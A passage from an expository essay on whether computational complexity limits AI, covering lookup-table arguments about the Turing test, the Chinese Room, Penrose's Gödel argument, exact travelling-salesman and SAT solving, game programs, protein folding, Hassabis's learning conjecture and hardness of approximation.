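| 6 | 600 | 216 million characters | 10⁹⁰ |
| 50 | 5,000 | 125 billion characters | 10⁷⁵⁰ |

At 100 characters per reply, the table for a single remark would take up about 100 million gigabytes, which a large data centre could hold. The table for six remarks would have more entries than there are atoms in the observable universe (roughly 10⁸⁰).

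A polynomial limit on size therefore makes the Turing test stricter. A program within the limit cannot store a reply to every possible conversation, so it must work out most replies from something more compact, such as general knowledge and rules for applying it. The exponent 3 is arbitrary, but any fixed exponent rules out the lookup table once conversations are long enough.

The limit still allows some simple tricks. Block describes ELIZA, Joseph Weizenbaum's program that imitated a psychiatrist. It picked out key words and might answer a remark about the user's father with "What else comes to mind when you think of your father?" ELIZA had only about 200 lines of code, yet it fooled people in short conversations, though rarely for long if they set out to test it.

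### The Chinese Room

The philosopher John Searle published a related thought experiment in 1980. In it, a person who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rule book. Chinese speakers pass in written questions, and the person sends back fluent answers by following the rules. Searle concludes that a computer could pass the Turing test in Chinese without understanding a word, because it too would only be manipulating symbols.

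Many critics replied that the story encourages readers to imagine something as simple as a lookup table. Aaronson explains that if the book instead contained a compact and efficient program, readers would have to account for how so short a program could converse so well. The natural explanation is that the program represents abstract concepts and can learn and reason. *Is Complexity Important for Philosophy of Mind?* (Šekrst and Skansi, 2021) reports the computer scientist Ian Parberry's objection that the lookup version of the room is impossible. The book would grow exponentially with the length of the questions, and nobody could search it fast enough to pass for a Chinese speaker.

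Parberry's objection works against a book of stored replies, but the person could instead carry out a compact program by hand. At one operation a second, a person would need about 200 years to produce each token of the small Llama model that Sikka and Sikka measured. This slowdown is a large constant factor rather than exponential growth, and working faster would reduce it. Speed also doesn't affect Searle's question of whether carrying out a program amounts to understanding.

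Aaronson finds the critics' reply interesting but does not endorse it. It would mean that two programs could behave identically, yet one would be conscious and the other not, because only one stays within the polynomial limit on size. Either way, Searle's argument is no obstacle to superintelligence as Bostrom defines it, since Searle allows that a program might pass every behavioural test.

### A conversation as an interactive proof

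In *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (2007), the computer scientist Stuart Shieber argues that a short conversation can show that a machine is not using a lookup table. In an interactive proof, one party convinces another of a claim by answering questions it could not have predicted.

For example, a prover claims that two large networks differ in structure and not only in the labels on their points. The verifier cannot check this directly in a reasonable time. She secretly picks one of the networks at random, shuffles its labels, and asks the prover which one she picked. If the claim is true, a powerful enough prover can always answer correctly. If it is false, the shuffled network matches both originals, and the prover can only guess. The chance of guessing right 20 times in a row is less than one in a million.

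Shieber presents this as an analogy for the Turing test, not a formal equivalence. The test first has to show that the machine could also have answered questions the judge did not ask. Suppose the judge draws k sequences of questions at random from all possible sequences, and the machine answers at least three-quarters of them sensibly. If it could answer no more than half of all sequences sensibly, the probability of doing this well would be below e^(−k/16). That bound is about one in 500 for 100 sequences and one in 10²⁷ for 1,000.

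The test also has to rule out memorised replies. Logic alone cannot exclude them, so Shieber argues from physical limits. If every region of space 10⁻³⁵ metres across held one bit, the universe could store about 10¹⁸⁴ bits, which he rounds up to 10²⁰⁰. A table that covers conversations of n bits needs about 2ⁿ entries, which exceeds 10²⁰⁰ when n is about 670. At roughly one bit per character of English, this is 140 words, or less than a minute of speech. Even if the universe could store 10¹²⁰⁰ bits, a conversation of about 800 words would be enough to rule out memorisation.

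These figures agree with Miller's estimate. At one bit per character, a 100-character sentence carries 100 bits, which allows about 10³⁰ different sentences. Using that number instead of Block's 10¹⁵, it would take only three remarks from the judge, rather than six, to require more replies than there are atoms.

The calculation assumes random questions, but human judges have habits, and a designer who knew them could prepare for far fewer questions. Shieber describes a similar weakness in published transcripts, whose readers cannot tell whether the judge chose questions that the machine was known to handle well. He also gives a six-line program that passes two Turing tests at once by sending each judge's messages to the other judge. He claims only to have answered Block, and leaves open whether some other argument shows that passing the test is not enough for intelligence.

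### Whether a limit on resources marks a difference in kind

Block anticipated the objection that his machine is too big to exist. He replied that it only has to be logically possible, because he was arguing about the concept of intelligence. He added that if matter were infinitely divisible, its tapes might fit inside a head. Shieber answers that current physics limits the information in a region of space, however finely its matter is divided.

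Block has a better objection to a definition of intelligence that requires avoiding exponential growth in resources. If a system must avoid that growth however long the conversation lasts, people may not qualify as intelligent. Brains may use exponential methods that work only because the tasks people face are short enough. If a system only has to delay the growth, his machine might qualify too, with some tricks to save memory. Shieber's figures make it doubtful that the machine could do so for any conversation longer than a few minutes, but they don't show that brains avoid exponential methods.

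A related objection is that classes such as P describe how resources grow as inputs get longer without limit, whereas a human life contains a limited amount of conversation. Aaronson concedes that it may not make sense to extend the Turing test to arbitrarily long conversations. If conversations have a fixed maximum length, even the giant table counts as a constant-sized program, so the classes cannot exclude it.

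But the argument can be restated without asymptotic classes. Aaronson counts a program as efficient if a physical system of about 10¹¹ neurons and 10¹⁴ connections could plausibly run it. Even if each connection could store a whole reply, the system could hold only a tenth of the replies needed to answer every possible first remark by the judge.

The computer scientist Drew McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, questions the assumption that the table is stupid. If cognitive scientists had a program that modelled a human mind, automatic rules for transforming programs could turn it into a table that gives the same replies. The table would also have to store pauses, since the person modelled would take longer to divide 40,803 by 203 than to add 347 and 702. McDermott argues that anyone who credits the original program with mental states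 should also credit the table with them, because it is an optimised version of that program. On his view, a system's size does not determine whether it is intelligent. Block would say that the table only repeats the results of earlier thinking. No theorem in complexity theory settles which of them is right.

Šekrst and Skansi conclude that complexity is important for the philosophy of mind. They argue that fast and efficient computation is not sufficient for consciousness, since an ordinary computer easily multiplies ten-digit numbers without being conscious. But they think it seems necessary "for selected problems". They also distinguish computing from solving, and argue that a lookup table computes answers without solving anything.

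Šekrst and Skansi partly undermine their own argument. They suggest that people would more readily see intelligence in a quick answer that used a vast memory than in a slow one that used little. A lookup table gives that kind of quick answer. They also consider finding the shortest tour irrelevant to whether a system is intelligent, while a solution to an NP-complete problem would matter because it could be used for many others. But a fast method for finding shortest tours would also solve the yes-or-no version, which is NP-complete, so it would be just as widely useful.

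### Penrose's argument from Gödel

The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose, following the philosopher John Lucas, uses Gödel's incompleteness theorem to argue that people can do something no computer can. A set of formal rules is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. Gödel showed that consistent rules strong enough for ordinary arithmetic cannot prove their own consistency. Lucas and Penrose reason that a computer following such rules can never establish that they are consistent, whereas a human mathematician can, through some kind of direct insight. They conclude that no computer could simulate a mathematician. Like Wiedermann's argument against superintelligence, this one is about computability, so a proof that P equals NP would not affect it.

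Aaronson summarises three replies:

- People make mistakes. If a computer may make them too, it does not have to follow rules that anyone knows to be sound, and Gödel's theorem no longer applies.
- Mathematicians do not reliably see whether rules are consistent. The logician Gottlob Frege was wrong about his own system.
- A programmer could make a computer print that it believes its rules are consistent, and answer questions about why. If that does not count because the computer lacks real understanding, the argument is no longer about an ability that a test could detect.

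The lookup table strengthens the last reply, because a large enough table could contain everything a mathematician would ever say about consistency. Penrose responds that a table could just as well be full of false theorems, and that a computer would have the right one only by an absurdly unlikely accident. Aaronson regards this as a retreat from the claim that people can pass a test that computers must fail. He thinks Penrose could have argued coherently that simulating a mathematician takes exponential resources, but Penrose did not make that argument.

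The theorems that AI systems proved in 2026 show that machines either have the insight Penrose describes or can do a good deal of research mathematics without it. They do not refute him, since he never claimed that computers could not find new proofs.

### Whether people can solve what machines cannot

If people could solve every NP-complete problem in polynomial time, that would be excellent evidence that ordinary computers cannot simulate brains efficiently. Aaronson sees no reason to believe that people can do this. Factoring is in NP, so people with this ability should be able to factor enormous numbers, but computers are better at factoring than people are. He even doubts that the unaided mind can quickly solve every problem in P, such as testing whether a large number is prime. Someone could follow the algorithm step by step with pencil and paper, but then it is hard to say why those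 aids should be allowed and a computer should not.

To show that people can efficiently solve hard problems such as the travelling salesman problem, experimenters would have to give them ever larger puzzles whose best solutions were already known, and find that people kept solving them exactly in times that rose only slowly. The solutions would have to be known beforehand because someone who drew the shortest tour of Sweden by eye could not know it was the shortest without the long computation that proved it. Aaronson argues against such an ability using examples like factoring, not experiments of this kind.

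He allows that humans might have other advantages. Painting or poetry might be unrelated to NP-complete problems, meaning that a fast method for either would not help with the other. In that case no polynomial-time program could recognise great art, because if one could, creating great art would be a problem in NP. People might also be better at special cases of NP-complete problems that have a pattern they can see.

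Aaronson's example of such a pattern is the pigeonhole principle, which states that 1,001 pigeons cannot each have their own hole if there are only 1,000 holes. A logical formula describing such an arrangement needs about a million variables, one for each pairing of a pigeon with a hole, and about half a billion conditions. A person who recognises what the formula describes can see at once that it has no solution. The standard solvers in 2011 would keep trying arrangements for an exponential number of steps, and theorists have proved that large classes of algorithms cannot avoid this. But those proofs cover only particular methods of reasoning, and a program that could count would find the contradiction by comparing the number of pigeons with the number of holes.

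Aaronson suggested that people might keep their lead in more meaningful searches, such as proving Fermat's Last Theorem or designing faster algorithms. He put the burden of proof on anyone who claims that no efficient program could ever detect the patterns people use. That claim is harder to defend if the proofs for the 3-SAT algorithms of October 2026 hold up, because AI systems will have designed faster algorithms for a problem that people had worked on for decades.

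### Why no reasoner knows everything that follows

Turing thought that people who believed machines could never surprise anyone were wrongly assuming that a mind grasps all the consequences of a fact as soon as it learns the fact. Many formal theories of knowledge make the same assumption, and the philosopher Jaakko Hintikka called the resulting difficulty the problem of logical omniscience. Aaronson points out that people can know the rules of chess without knowing whether White can force a win.

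Even keeping one's beliefs consistent can be too hard. Suppose someone's beliefs concern 100 basic statements, each either true or false. Checking whether the beliefs could all be true together is a SAT problem with 100 variables, far too many for brute force. If P differs from NP, no method can check every set of beliefs in polynomial time.

A practical algorithm for NP would make this kind of check quick, but it would not make anyone omniscient. A finite mind cannot hold all the consequences of a belief, because there are infinitely many. For example, "grass is green" implies "grass is green or snow is black", and any other statement could replace the second half. In logics expressive enough for most mathematics, no algorithm can decide in every case whether one statement follows from another.

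The philosopher Christopher Cherniak concluded that theories of rationality should use a weaker standard, which he called minimal rationality. Under this standard, an agent must make some of the useful inferences that its beliefs support, but need not make them all. An agent that made none could hardly be said to have beliefs, and no real agent could make them all. The principle applies to machines as much as to people. Aaronson names Cherniak's work among the closest in spirit to his own.

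Aaronson proposes that much of what people call knowledge is knowing a good method for answering a whole family of questions. In an example he borrows from the philosopher Robert Stalnaker, many people can quickly confirm that 43 × 37 = 1,591 but cannot quickly name the prime factors of 1,591, although the two answers contain the same information. On Aaronson's account, these people know a fast method for multiplying but not one for factoring.

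An agent that can carry out two procedures can also carry out one after the other, but this need not make it omniscient. In 1965 the computer scientist Alan Cobham gave axioms that show why. They start with simple operations, including addition and multiplication, and allow these to be chained together and repeated a limited number of times. The functions built this way are exactly those that a computer can calculate in polynomial time. An agent could therefore master everything that follows from its basic skills and still lack others. For example, if n-by-n chess had no limit on moves, even a superintelligence that knew the rules perfectly would have no fast method that could tell who wins from every position.

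## Whether real problems are as hard as the worst case

A hardness proof shows that difficult inputs exist, but they may never come up in practice. If real problems usually have regularities that a solver can exploit, hardness results will seldom limit what an AI can do. Researchers have proved hardness results for routing, logical formulas, board games and protein folding, and have also spent decades working on practical solutions, so these four subjects offer a test of whether real problems have such regularities.

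### Routes through thousands of places

*Exact solutions to the traveling salesman problem*, by the University of Waterloo mathematician Bill Cook (not Stephen Cook, who discovered NP-completeness), argues against the popular view that NP-hardness puts realistic examples beyond exact solution. People who hold this view ignore nearly 70 years of work on the travelling salesman problem. Cook quotes the mathematician Julia Robinson, who in 1949 described the problem as finding the best route when the number of cities is moderately large, "say n = 50".

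The number of possible tours of the 24,978 places in Sweden has about 99,000 digits. Researchers proved that Keld Helsgaun's tour is the shortest by calculating lower bounds on tour length instead of checking every tour. Suppose, for example, that six towns form two clusters of three. Roads within a cluster are 1 kilometre long, and roads between clusters are 10. A linear program assigns each road a value from 0 to 1, where 1 means that the tour uses it, and finds the values that give the smallest total length. The values must satisfy rules that hold for every real tour.

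One rule is that the values of the roads at each town must add up to two, because a tour enters and leaves each town. Two separate triangles obey this rule, with a total length of 6 kilometres, but they are not a tour. Another rule is that the values of the roads leaving a cluster must add up to at least two. Adding this rule raises the smallest possible total to 24 kilometres. A tour that uses two roads in each cluster and two between them is 24 kilometres long, so it must be the shortest, and there is no need to check the others.

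Mathematicians call these added rules cutting planes. When new ones stop helping, the program picks a road and splits the problem in two, one part for tours that use the road and one for tours that don't. It discards any part whose lower bound rules out a better tour than the best one known.

For Sweden, cutting planes alone proved that no tour could be more than 0.0241 percent shorter than Helsgaun's, according to the University of Waterloo. Closing that gap took five rounds of splitting, the last with 167,263 subproblems. Finding good tours took far less computation. The University of Waterloo's computation log, *SW24978*, lists a tour from August 2001 that was only 0.01 percent longer than the optimum. It took about five and a half days on one 500-megahertz processor, whereas the proof took about 85 years on a much faster one.

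The table shows how far the best known tour could be from the shortest in six large instances.

| Instance | Stops | Year of latest result | Largest possible excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places in Sweden | 24,978 | 2004 | none |
| Pubs in the UK | 49,687 | 2018 | none |
| Bars in South Korea | 81,998 | 2025 | none |
| Locations on a computer chip | 85,900 | 2006 | none |
| Places around the world | 1,904,711 | 2025 | 0.0471 percent |
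| Stars | 2,079,471 | 2020 | 0.00074 percent |

The chip result comes from the University of Waterloo's *Optimal Tours*. The South Korean tour is the largest road-map instance anyone has solved. The University of Waterloo's *korea81998 Computation* reports that Helsgaun found a shortest tour the day after he received the data, but proving that no tour was shorter took another two months. The whole computation used about 44 processor-years, compared with 250 for the British pubs. The researchers had changed both their methods and their machines, and they wonder whether they just got lucky with the new methods on this map.

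The best known world tour is about 7.5 million kilometres long, according to the University of Waterloo's *World TSP*. Yuichi Nagata found it in October 2025, beating the previous record by 44 metres. It could still be up to 3,538 kilometres longer than the shortest possible tour, because nobody has improved the lower bound since 2007. The tour of the stars has more stops, but the gap between its length and the lower bound is proportionally about 60 times smaller (University of Waterloo, *Finding a very-close-to-optimal tour through 2,079,471 stars*, 2020). The number of stops is therefore a poor guide to how hard an instance is.

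Small instances can also be very hard. Stefan Hougardy and Xianghui Zhong arranged points in the plane so that the basic linear programming bound is almost a quarter below the length of the shortest tour. Concorde, the program that solved the Sweden instance, needs several days to solve one of these arrangements with 200 points, more than a million times as long as it takes on a typical test instance of that size. Concorde's success on real maps therefore depends on initial bounds that are nearly exact, and no theorem guarantees such bounds for new routing problems.

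### How solvers handle large formulas

SAT is NP-complete, yet engineers now use SAT solvers as ordinary tools. *Complexity no Bar to AI* lists computer security, theorem proving and the checking of programs among their uses, and mentions planning problems that become formulas with millions of variables and conditions. Most of these solvers rely on conflict-driven clause learning, in which each failed attempt produces a new condition that rules out similar failures. ("Clause" is the technical word for a condition.) Take a formula with five variables and four conditions:

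1. not A, or not C, or D
2. not C, or E
3. not A, or not D, or not E
4. B, or C, or E

The solver begins by guessing that A is true. Nothing follows yet, so it guesses that B is true, and then that C is true. Now the first condition forces D to be true and the second forces E to be true. But the third condition fails, because A, D and E are all true.

A simple search would go back and change the last guess, but the solver first works out which guesses caused the failure. The third condition rules out A, D and E all being true. C forces E, so A, C and D can't all be true. A and C together force D, so A and C can't both be true. The solver adds this as a fifth condition, "not A, or not C".

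The guess about B didn't contribute to the failure, so the solver undoes it along with the guess about C. It keeps A true, and the new condition immediately makes C false. If it then sets B and D to true, the third condition makes E false, and every condition holds.

A learned condition with two literals rules out a quarter of all settings, however many variables the formula has. In a formula about a computer chip, for example, a few signals may cause a fault whatever the rest of the chip is doing, and one short condition can record this. If the solver derives a contradiction without guessing, it has proved that the formula has no solution.

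The annual SAT Competition shows how well the method works. Its main track gives each solver several hundred formulas and 5,000 seconds per formula. The solver Kissat won in 2020 and 2024, and modified versions of it won in 2021 and 2022. These winners solved roughly two-thirds to four-fifths of the formulas. The organisers avoid formulas that are too easy to show which solvers are better, so a solver will usually do better in everyday use. Still, some formulas from practical problems go unsolved every year, and theorists have no full explanation of why so many others are easy.

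### The pigeonhole formulas

Theorists have proved that clause learning fails on the pigeonhole formulas, which require a separate hole for every pigeon when there is one more pigeon than holes. With 20 holes, such a formula has 420 variables and 4,221 conditions, which is tiny by industrial standards.

Clause learning combines conditions using a single rule, which logicians call resolution. From one condition that contains X and another that contains "not X", it derives a condition that contains everything else in the two. When a solver reports that a formula has no solution, its learned conditions amount to a resolution proof about as long as the run. In 1985, Armin Haken proved that every resolution proof for the pigeonhole formulas is exponentially long. A solver that uses only clause learning therefore takes exponential time on them, however well it chooses its guesses. This result doesn't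 depend on whether P equals NP.

The formulas are still easy for a method that can add. Suppose there are three pigeons and two holes. The conditions for the first hole allow at most one pigeon from each pair. Adding up the three pairs counts every pigeon twice, so twice the number of pigeons in the hole is at most 3. The number is therefore at most 1.5, and since it is a whole number, at most 1. The same is true of the second hole, so the two holes hold at most two pigeons, and the third is left without one. Adding and rounding like this is a cutting-plane argument, like those used in routing, and the proof's size grows only polynomially with the number of holes.

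Structure makes an instance easier only for a method that can use it. Some programs now look for counting patterns before they start the search, which removes one such weakness. In arguments about AI, a solver's failure on a family of formulas is therefore weak evidence that a better solver would fail too. But a better method does not always exist, and cipher designers try to ensure that none does.

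### Why programs win at games they cannot solve

The hardness of chess and Go is more certain than that of routing or SAT. Theorists have proved that chess with no limit on moves and Go under a common version of its rules are both EXPTIME-hard on an n-by-n board, so solving them takes exponential time in the worst case even if P equals NP. Yet DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol four games to one in 2016, and chess programs had overtaken people years earlier.

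These facts are compatible because the theorem is about what happens as the board grows, while a tournament board has a fixed size. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, says in his Nobel lecture, *Accelerating scientific discovery with AI* (2024), that Go has about 10¹⁷⁰ possible positions. A table of the right move for each would be impossible to build, but its size would be fixed, so the theorem does not establish how hard the ordinary game is. The proofs also rely on positions in which groups of pieces work like the parts of a computer, and these are unlikely to arise when both players are trying to win.

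The theorem is also about determining the winner with certainty, which the programs don't do. AlphaGo uses neural networks to suggest promising moves and estimate who is ahead, and it searches only the lines of play that look worthwhile. If each position offers about 250 legal moves, looking ten moves ahead would mean examining about 10²⁴ sequences. If a network reliably picks out the five best candidates each time, fewer than ten million remain. The number still grows exponentially with search depth, but much more slowly. A program that does this well can beat a person without determining who would win under perfect play.

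Chess shows how large the remaining gap is. Programmers have worked out perfect play for every position with up to seven pieces. There are more than 400 trillion of these positions, and in some the winner needs over 500 moves to force checkmate. A game starts with 32 pieces, and even with computers, nobody has determined whether White can force a win from the opening position.

Go programs have weaknesses that opponents can exploit. Researchers trained an opponent to look for flaws in KataGo, one of the strongest programs. The opponent learned to win by surrounding a group of stones that was itself wrapped around another group. In 2023, the amateur Kellin Pelrine used the same plan to win 14 of 15 games against a KataGo-based program. Strong human players would have seen the danger. The program's high average performance had hidden the positions it judged badly, and researchers found them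 only by searching for them. This matters for an AI with adversaries, because they will look for its worst cases.

### Protein folding

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what it does. *Complexity no Bar to AI* quotes Ramez Naam's claim that some important cases of protein folding are exponentially difficult.

A simplified model supports the claim about folding. It has only two kinds of amino acid, those that avoid water (H) and those that don't (P), and it places the chain on a grid. The best fold brings the most H units next to each other. On a flat grid, the chain HPPH has no such contact when straight and one when bent into a U. In 1998, theorists proved that finding the best fold is NP-hard for long chains, on both flat and three-dimensional grids.

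By Hassabis's figures, a typical protein could take about 10³⁰⁰ shapes, and trying them all would take longer than the age of the universe. Yet proteins in nature fold within milliseconds, a puzzle that the biologist Cyrus Levinthal pointed out. This is probably because evolution selected for chains that fold quickly and reliably. A chain that got stuck in the wrong shape would not have worked, and the organism would have been worse off. Naturally occurring proteins are therefore a very unusual sample of all possible chains. The hardness proof relies on chains that encode arbitrary hard problems, and natural selection would not have favored those.

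AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, takes advantage of this. It learned from about 170,000 structures that biologists had determined by experiment. It also compares a protein with its relatives in other species, because two amino acids that tend to change together during evolution probably touch in the folded protein. In a 2020 contest on structures that the organisers had not yet published, its predictions were accurate to about the width of an atom. DeepMind later predicted shapes for about 200 million proteins, and Hassabis shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for the work.

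But AlphaFold did not solve the problem that theorists had proved hard. It doesn't find the lowest-energy shape of an arbitrary chain or prove that no better shape exists. It also has much less information to use when a protein has no known relatives. In the interview *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026), Hassabis describes its output as a static snapshot. Proteins change shape as they work, and some have no fixed shape. A later version, AlphaFold 3, predicts how pairs of molecules interact, but he says modelling a whole cell will require much more, because many molecules act on one another in cascades.

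### Hassabis's conjecture

Hassabis generalized from these successes in his Nobel lecture, conjecturing that any pattern that nature can generate or contain "can be efficiently discovered and modelled by a classical learning algorithm". A classical algorithm runs on an ordinary computer rather than a quantum one. In his approach, a system first does an enormous amount of computation to learn a model of its subject, then uses the model to guide a search, which he says takes only polynomial time. He added that if classical systems could model certain quantum systems, this might have big implications for complexity theory, "including P=NP".

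He gave his reasons in a July 2025 interview, the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Demis Hassabis*. He argued that natural things have survived some process of selection, which he calls "survival of the stablest". Evolution shaped living things, weathering shaped mountains, and planets in unstable orbits are no longer there. What lasts is not random, so it should have a pattern that a neural network can learn. He allowed that factoring large numbers may be an exception, with no pattern to learn, in which case it might need a quantum computer. Chaotic systems, where tiny differences at the start lead to unrelated outcomes, could also be hard to model.

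The conjecture does not imply that P equals NP, and Hassabis told Manyika he suspects the two are not equal. He claims that systems like AlphaFold can answer some very complex questions "approximately optimally" in polynomial time, after a large amount of advance computation. He also accepts that no practical system can be the best at every task, citing the "no free lunch" theorem.

The two prominent examples are weak evidence about polynomial time. AlphaGo played on a board of one size, so its victories do not show how the computation needed to play well grows with the size of the board. To find out, researchers would have to train programs for larger and larger boards and measure how much computation it takes to keep the quality of play the same.

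### What complexity theorists object to

Theorists have studied computation done in advance for decades, although Hassabis told Manyika that they don't normally consider it. They call its result "advice", a string of bits that a program may consult and that depends only on the length of the input. *How Does Machine Learning Manage Complexity?* (Fortnow, 2026) treats the weights of a trained network as advice of this kind. A leading model has about a trillion weights and takes inputs of about a million tokens, so the length of the advice is roughly the square of the length of the input.

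In 1980, Richard Karp and Richard Lipton proved that if advice of polynomial length were enough to solve NP-complete problems quickly, every question in the polynomial hierarchy would reduce to one with a single "there is" and a single "for every", however many times the original alternated between them. Most theorists think this very unlikely. If they are right, no amount of training can produce a network of reasonable size that handles the worst cases of SAT. Hassabis does not claim otherwise, but the result limits what his two-stage recipe can do.

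Another objection concerns his inference from what nature does to what a machine can learn. He argues that because physics folds proteins in milliseconds, a computer that could mimic the process should manage it too. That would be a reason to expect that a computer can run the process if it knows the rules, but not that it can discover the rules from examples.

A theorem in Fortnow's paper shows the difference. A pseudorandom generator is a fast program that stretches a short random key into a long string that no fast test can distinguish from coin tosses. Suppose the key has 256 bits and the output has a million. The output has a strong pattern, because at most 2²⁵⁶ of the 2^1,000,000 possible strings can occur. Fortnow proves that if a learner's model calculates probabilities quickly and fits the generator's output at least as well as coin-tossing does, the model must be almost identical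 to coin-tossing. Encoding this output with such a model therefore takes nearly a million bits, although a 256-bit key and a short program could reproduce it.

The theorem assumes that pseudorandom generators exist, as nearly all cryptographers believe, and computers run such programs all the time. If people and their computers count as part of nature, Hassabis's conjecture is false as he worded it. If they don't, he needs to define "natural", which he has not done. In the podcast, he said he and colleagues were working on whether there should be a new class for the problems in natural systems that neural networks can solve. Nobody can prove or refute the conjecture until that class is defined.

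Fortnow's paper also helps to explain why learning works as well as it does. A model that gives probabilities can represent the regular part of a complicated process and treat the rest as chance, so it doesn't have to be right every time. This is how a language model can write good prose without predicting exactly what any particular author would have written next. But such a model will miss any pattern that no fast test can distinguish from noise.

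Objections from physics depend less on man-made ciphers. Quantum Frontiers' *Can AI Predict the Quantum Universe?* notes that nature is quantum mechanical and that there are reasons to think some quantum systems, at least heavily engineered ones, are beyond classical prediction. Proofs about learning have been slow to reach natural examples. Gyurik and Dunjko (2023), in *Exponential separations between classical and quantum learners*, note that for non-quantum data, researchers had shown an advantage for quantum learners only on artificial datasets inspired by cryptography. *Quantum machine learning advantages beyond hardness of evaluation* (2025) proves, under assumptions about complexity classes, that classical learners cannot reliably identify certain functions that quantum computers can calculate.

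*Hardness of recognizing phases of matter* (Schuster, Kufel and colleagues, 2025) covers a problem closer to ordinary physics: identifying the phase of an unknown quantum state, given many copies of it. A phase of matter is a category such as liquid, solid or magnet, and quantum physics adds more exotic ones. The paper proves, under a standard cryptographic assumption, that the time this takes can grow exponentially with the distance over which parts of the system are correlated, even on a quantum computer. The proof scrambles a state in a way that preserves its phase but makes it look random to any efficient test.

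The hardness result for recognising phases of matter concerns the worst case, and the paper notes that people recognise liquids, solids and magnets without difficulty. In the states it constructs, the forces that hold the system in its state act on more and more particles at once as the correlations get longer. In the usual models of materials, each force involves only a few particles, and whether phases can be hard to recognise under that restriction is an open question. The result therefore shows that not every phase of matter is easy to recognise, but it does not identify a known material whose phase a learning system would fail to recognise.

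The weakest part of Hassabis's account may be the line he draws between natural and artificial problems. Go is a human invention that natural selection did not shape, yet a neural network learned to play it better than any champion. Some natural systems, meanwhile, remain hard. A spin glass is an alloy in which neighbouring atoms pull each other's magnetism in conflicting directions. Finding its lowest-energy arrangement is NP-hard in three dimensions, and real samples do not reach it because they get stuck in other arrangements for longer than anyone can wait.

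Hassabis gave a better criterion later in the same podcast: neural networks are good at following a gradient if there is one. In Go, a slightly better position wins slightly more often, so a learner can tell when it is improving. When factoring a large number, a guess that is off by one is no more useful than one that is off by a billion. This criterion therefore separates Go from factoring, which "natural" does not. But whether there is a gradient can depend on how the problem is represented, just as the difficulty of the pigeonhole formulas depends on whether a solver can count, and nobody has a general way to tell in advance.

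## Whether approximation and typical cases escape the hardness

AlphaFold uses both standard ways around a hardness proof: accepting an answer close to the best and relying on inputs that are easier than the worst case. For some problems, theorists have proved that no fast method can always find a good approximate answer if P differs from NP. For others, they have found fast methods that get as close to the best answer as required.

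### Seven-eighths of the conditions

Suppose the aim is to meet as many conditions of a 3-SAT formula as possible, and each condition involves three different variables. Setting each variable by a coin toss meets 7/8 of the conditions on average. A condition such as "A, or not B, or D" fails only when A is false, B is true and D is false, so seven of the eight ways to set its variables meet it. The small formula with the variables A, B, C and D has four conditions, so its 16 settings meet 3.5 conditions on average. At least one setting must meet 3.5 or more, which means all four. By the same reasoning, every such formula with fewer than eight conditions has a solution.

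A computer can match this average without relying on luck. It sets one variable at a time, choosing the value that leaves the higher average over the unset variables. In the small formula, the average stays at 3.5 whether A is true or false. If A is true, making B true raises the average to 3.75, while making B false lowers it to 3.25. With A and B true, making C false raises it to 4, so every condition holds. The average never falls, so the method always meets at least 7/8 of the conditions.

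In 1997, Johan Håstad proved that for any fixed fraction between 7/8 and 1, such as 0.88, it is NP-hard to tell formulas that have a solution from formulas in which no setting meets more than that fraction of the conditions. A polynomial-time method that always met more than 88 percent of the conditions in solvable formulas of every size would therefore show that P equals NP. Choosing a setting by coin tosses meets about 8,750 of 10,000 conditions. If P differs from NP, even a superintelligence could not guarantee a noticeably larger share in polynomial time on the hardest formulas.

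Håstad's proof builds on the 1992 PCP ("probabilistically checkable proof") theorem. An ordinary reduction is too weak here, because a formula with no solution may have a setting that breaks only one condition in a million. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) uses Irit Dinur's version of the theorem, which turns any 3-SAT formula into a slightly longer one. The new formula has a solution if the original does; otherwise, every setting of it breaks at least a fixed fraction of its conditions. Someone who claims the original has a solution can therefore write down a setting for the new formula, and a checker need only test a small random sample of the conditions. A correct setting always passes. If the fixed fraction is 1 percent, a checker who tests 1,000 conditions will miss a false claim less than once in 20,000 attempts, however long the formula is.

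### Routes, cliques and colours

Routes are much easier to approximate. If a detour is never shorter than the direct way, a simple method finds a round trip at most twice as long as the shortest. It first links all the places into a tree, a network with no loops, using the least total length. This takes little computation. The tree is no longer than the shortest tour, because removing one leg from a tour also leaves every place linked. Walking round the tree uses each link twice, and skipping places already visited never lengthens the trip. For places in the plane with straight-line distances, Sanjeev Arora and Joseph Mitchell showed in 1996 that polynomial-time methods can come within any fixed margin of the optimum, such as 10 percent or 1 percent. The running time rises steeply as the margin shrinks.

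These guarantees depend on geometry. It is NP-complete to decide whether a round trip can visit each of n points exactly once, using only the links in a given network. This becomes a shortest-tour problem if every existing link has a length of 1 and every missing link has a length of a million times n. If the trip exists, the shortest tour has length n, and otherwise it is more than a million times as long. A fast method that always came within a factor of a million of the shortest tour could therefore be used to decide whether the trip exists. The same argument works for any other fixed factor.

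Finding the largest clique is the standard example of a problem that resists approximation. Work by Håstad and David Zuckerman shows that, among networks of n points, it is NP-hard to tell those with a clique of n^0.9 points from those whose largest clique has only n^0.1. In a network of ten billion points, those cliques would have a billion points and ten points. The theorem is about how the difficulty grows with n, not about networks of this particular size. It also holds for exponents closer to 1 and 0.

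Graph colouring, which means giving linked points different colours with as few colours as possible, is about as bad. According to *An O(n^0.1537)-Coloring Algorithm for 3-Colorable Graphs* (2026), the best known guarantee for networks in general is only slightly better than giving every point its own colour. Even when three colours are known to be enough, it is NP-hard to colour a network with five. The paper's algorithm for such networks uses about eight colours for a million points, if one ignores the constant factor.

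The table compares what fast methods can guarantee with what theorists have proved NP-hard. Two of its problems have not been described yet. The largest cut divides a network's points into two groups so that as many links as possible run between the groups. In the smallest cover problem, a host must leave out as few guests as possible so that no two of the rest are quarrelling. If the host repeatedly picks a quarrelling pair from the remaining guests and leaves out both, the number left out is at most twice the minimum, because at least one of each pair had to be left out anyway.

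| Problem | What a fast method guarantees | What is NP-hard to guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Most conditions met in 3-SAT | 7/8 of them | Any fixed fraction above 7/8 |
| Largest cut | 0.878 of the best | More than 16/17 (0.941) of the best |
| Smallest cover | Twice the minimum | Less than about 1.41 times the minimum |
| Shortest tour in the plane | Any fixed margin | The exact optimum |
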